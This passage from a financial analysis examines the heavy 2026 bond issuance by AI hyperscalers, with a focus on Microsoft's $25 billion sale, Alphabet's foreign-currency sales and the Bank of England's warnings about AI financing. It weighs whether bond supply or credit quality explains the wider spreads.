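Microsoft is the best test of the supply explanation, because it has the highest credit rating and had sold no US investment-grade bonds since 2017. When it returned in October, its banks suggested a spread of up to 135 basis points on the 40-year bonds. That matched the spread on comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower ratings. If lenders had been pricing credit quality alone, Microsoft's spread should have started lower. The final spread may have been narrower, since borrowers often reduce it when orders are strong.

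Research by AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea, supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's summary, AMRO found that announcements of hyperscaler bond sales raised the yield on 10-year US government bonds by nearly 4 basis points. Fear that Meta will default cannot explain the rise, because government bonds don't carry that risk. AMRO attributes the rise to the added supply of long bonds and to expectations about AI investment.

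J.P. Morgan also attributed the wider spreads to the faster pace of borrowing, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). The bank rejected the idea that insurers, who buy many long bonds, had reached their limits. In August, it estimated that hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion more high-grade debt before investors became much more worried about concentration.

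At $420 billion a year, $1.7 trillion would last about four years, or longer after subtracting repayments. Borrowing that much would also greatly increase the hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade index. Slok (2026), in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?*, finds that this share rose from 2.7% in July 2025 to 4.8% a year later. Sage Advisory put their dollar debt at over $360 billion, so the whole index is worth roughly $7.5 trillion. Adding $1.7 trillion of hyperscaler bonds and nothing else would raise their share to about 22%. Slok expects nearly 10% by 2030.

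J.P. Morgan's estimate also covers the group as a whole, while investors set limits for each company. Microsoft has plenty of unused borrowing capacity, but Oracle cannot use it. The bank estimated how much debt investors could hold, but did not say they would hold it at current yields. It also earns fees from bond sales and helped manage Microsoft's bond sale in October. Goldman was more cautious in July and expected saturation and concentration to limit borrowing more as bond sales accelerated.

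For Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, supply explains most of the evidence. For Oracle, credit quality matters at least as much, and Meta is somewhere in between. Heavy supply can also weaken credit quality over time, because a company that keeps borrowing has more debt to repay. Brill is fairly relaxed about this, since the hyperscalers' yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion since the end of 2024, nearly as much as their debt. But that measure leaves out the cost of replacing chips, one of these companies' largest costs.

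### Bond sales and spreads in October and November

Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale ended the lull. Azhar (2026), in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*, reported the plan on 29 October, and dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (2026) confirmed the amount the next day. Söderlund (2026), in *Storslam för Microsoft*, put the orders at more than four times the amount on offer.

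Investors had expected Microsoft to borrow. *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*, by the bond manager TwentyFour Asset Management, had described it as the only hyperscaler that had not yet used long bonds to fund its 2026 and 2027 capex, and so an obvious source of further issuance. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow, but its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had said it was ready to raise money when conditions were favorable. A forecast that limited borrowing to companies with a cash shortfall would have missed the whole $25 billion.

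Alphabet then turned to markets outside the United States, which fits its plan to sell bonds in the United States only twice a year. On 2 November it opened the €6 billion sale in seven parts, and investors ordered more than €17 billion. Ten days later it offered its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, and on 20 November it reported the Canadian sale. Borrowing abroad brings in new lenders and relies less on American funds that already own many Alphabet bonds. A count of US dollar bonds would have excluded everything Alphabet sold that month.

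The euro and Canadian sales raised about $11 billion, bringing the five companies' 2026 total to at least $265 billion before December. That is close to the $262 billion that Goldman's September forecast implies for the whole year.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing was growing quickly and was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was concerned that the many links between lenders, chipmakers, data center owners and AI companies made it easier for problems to spread. For example, a fund that loses money on AI shares may have to sell government bonds to raise cash, even if no hyperscaler has failed to pay its debts.

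The Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and around 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is $40 billion more than the other counts show for the usual five, but the Bank also counts SpaceX, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), and its total runs through December. SpaceX had probably sold $25–30 billion of bonds by early July.

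The Bank estimated that the six companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, including leases, came to just over $4 trillion. It expected AI businesses to need more finance in 2027. It also thought the demand for capital might be raising real interest rates worldwide, in which case hyperscalers and other borrowers could pay higher yields even if spreads stayed the same.

On 30 November, Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s, about where it had been in September, and wrote that the heavy supply of bonds had not affected the broader market so far. He was still keeping money in reserve because he expected AI companies' competition for capital to make their bonds cheaper.
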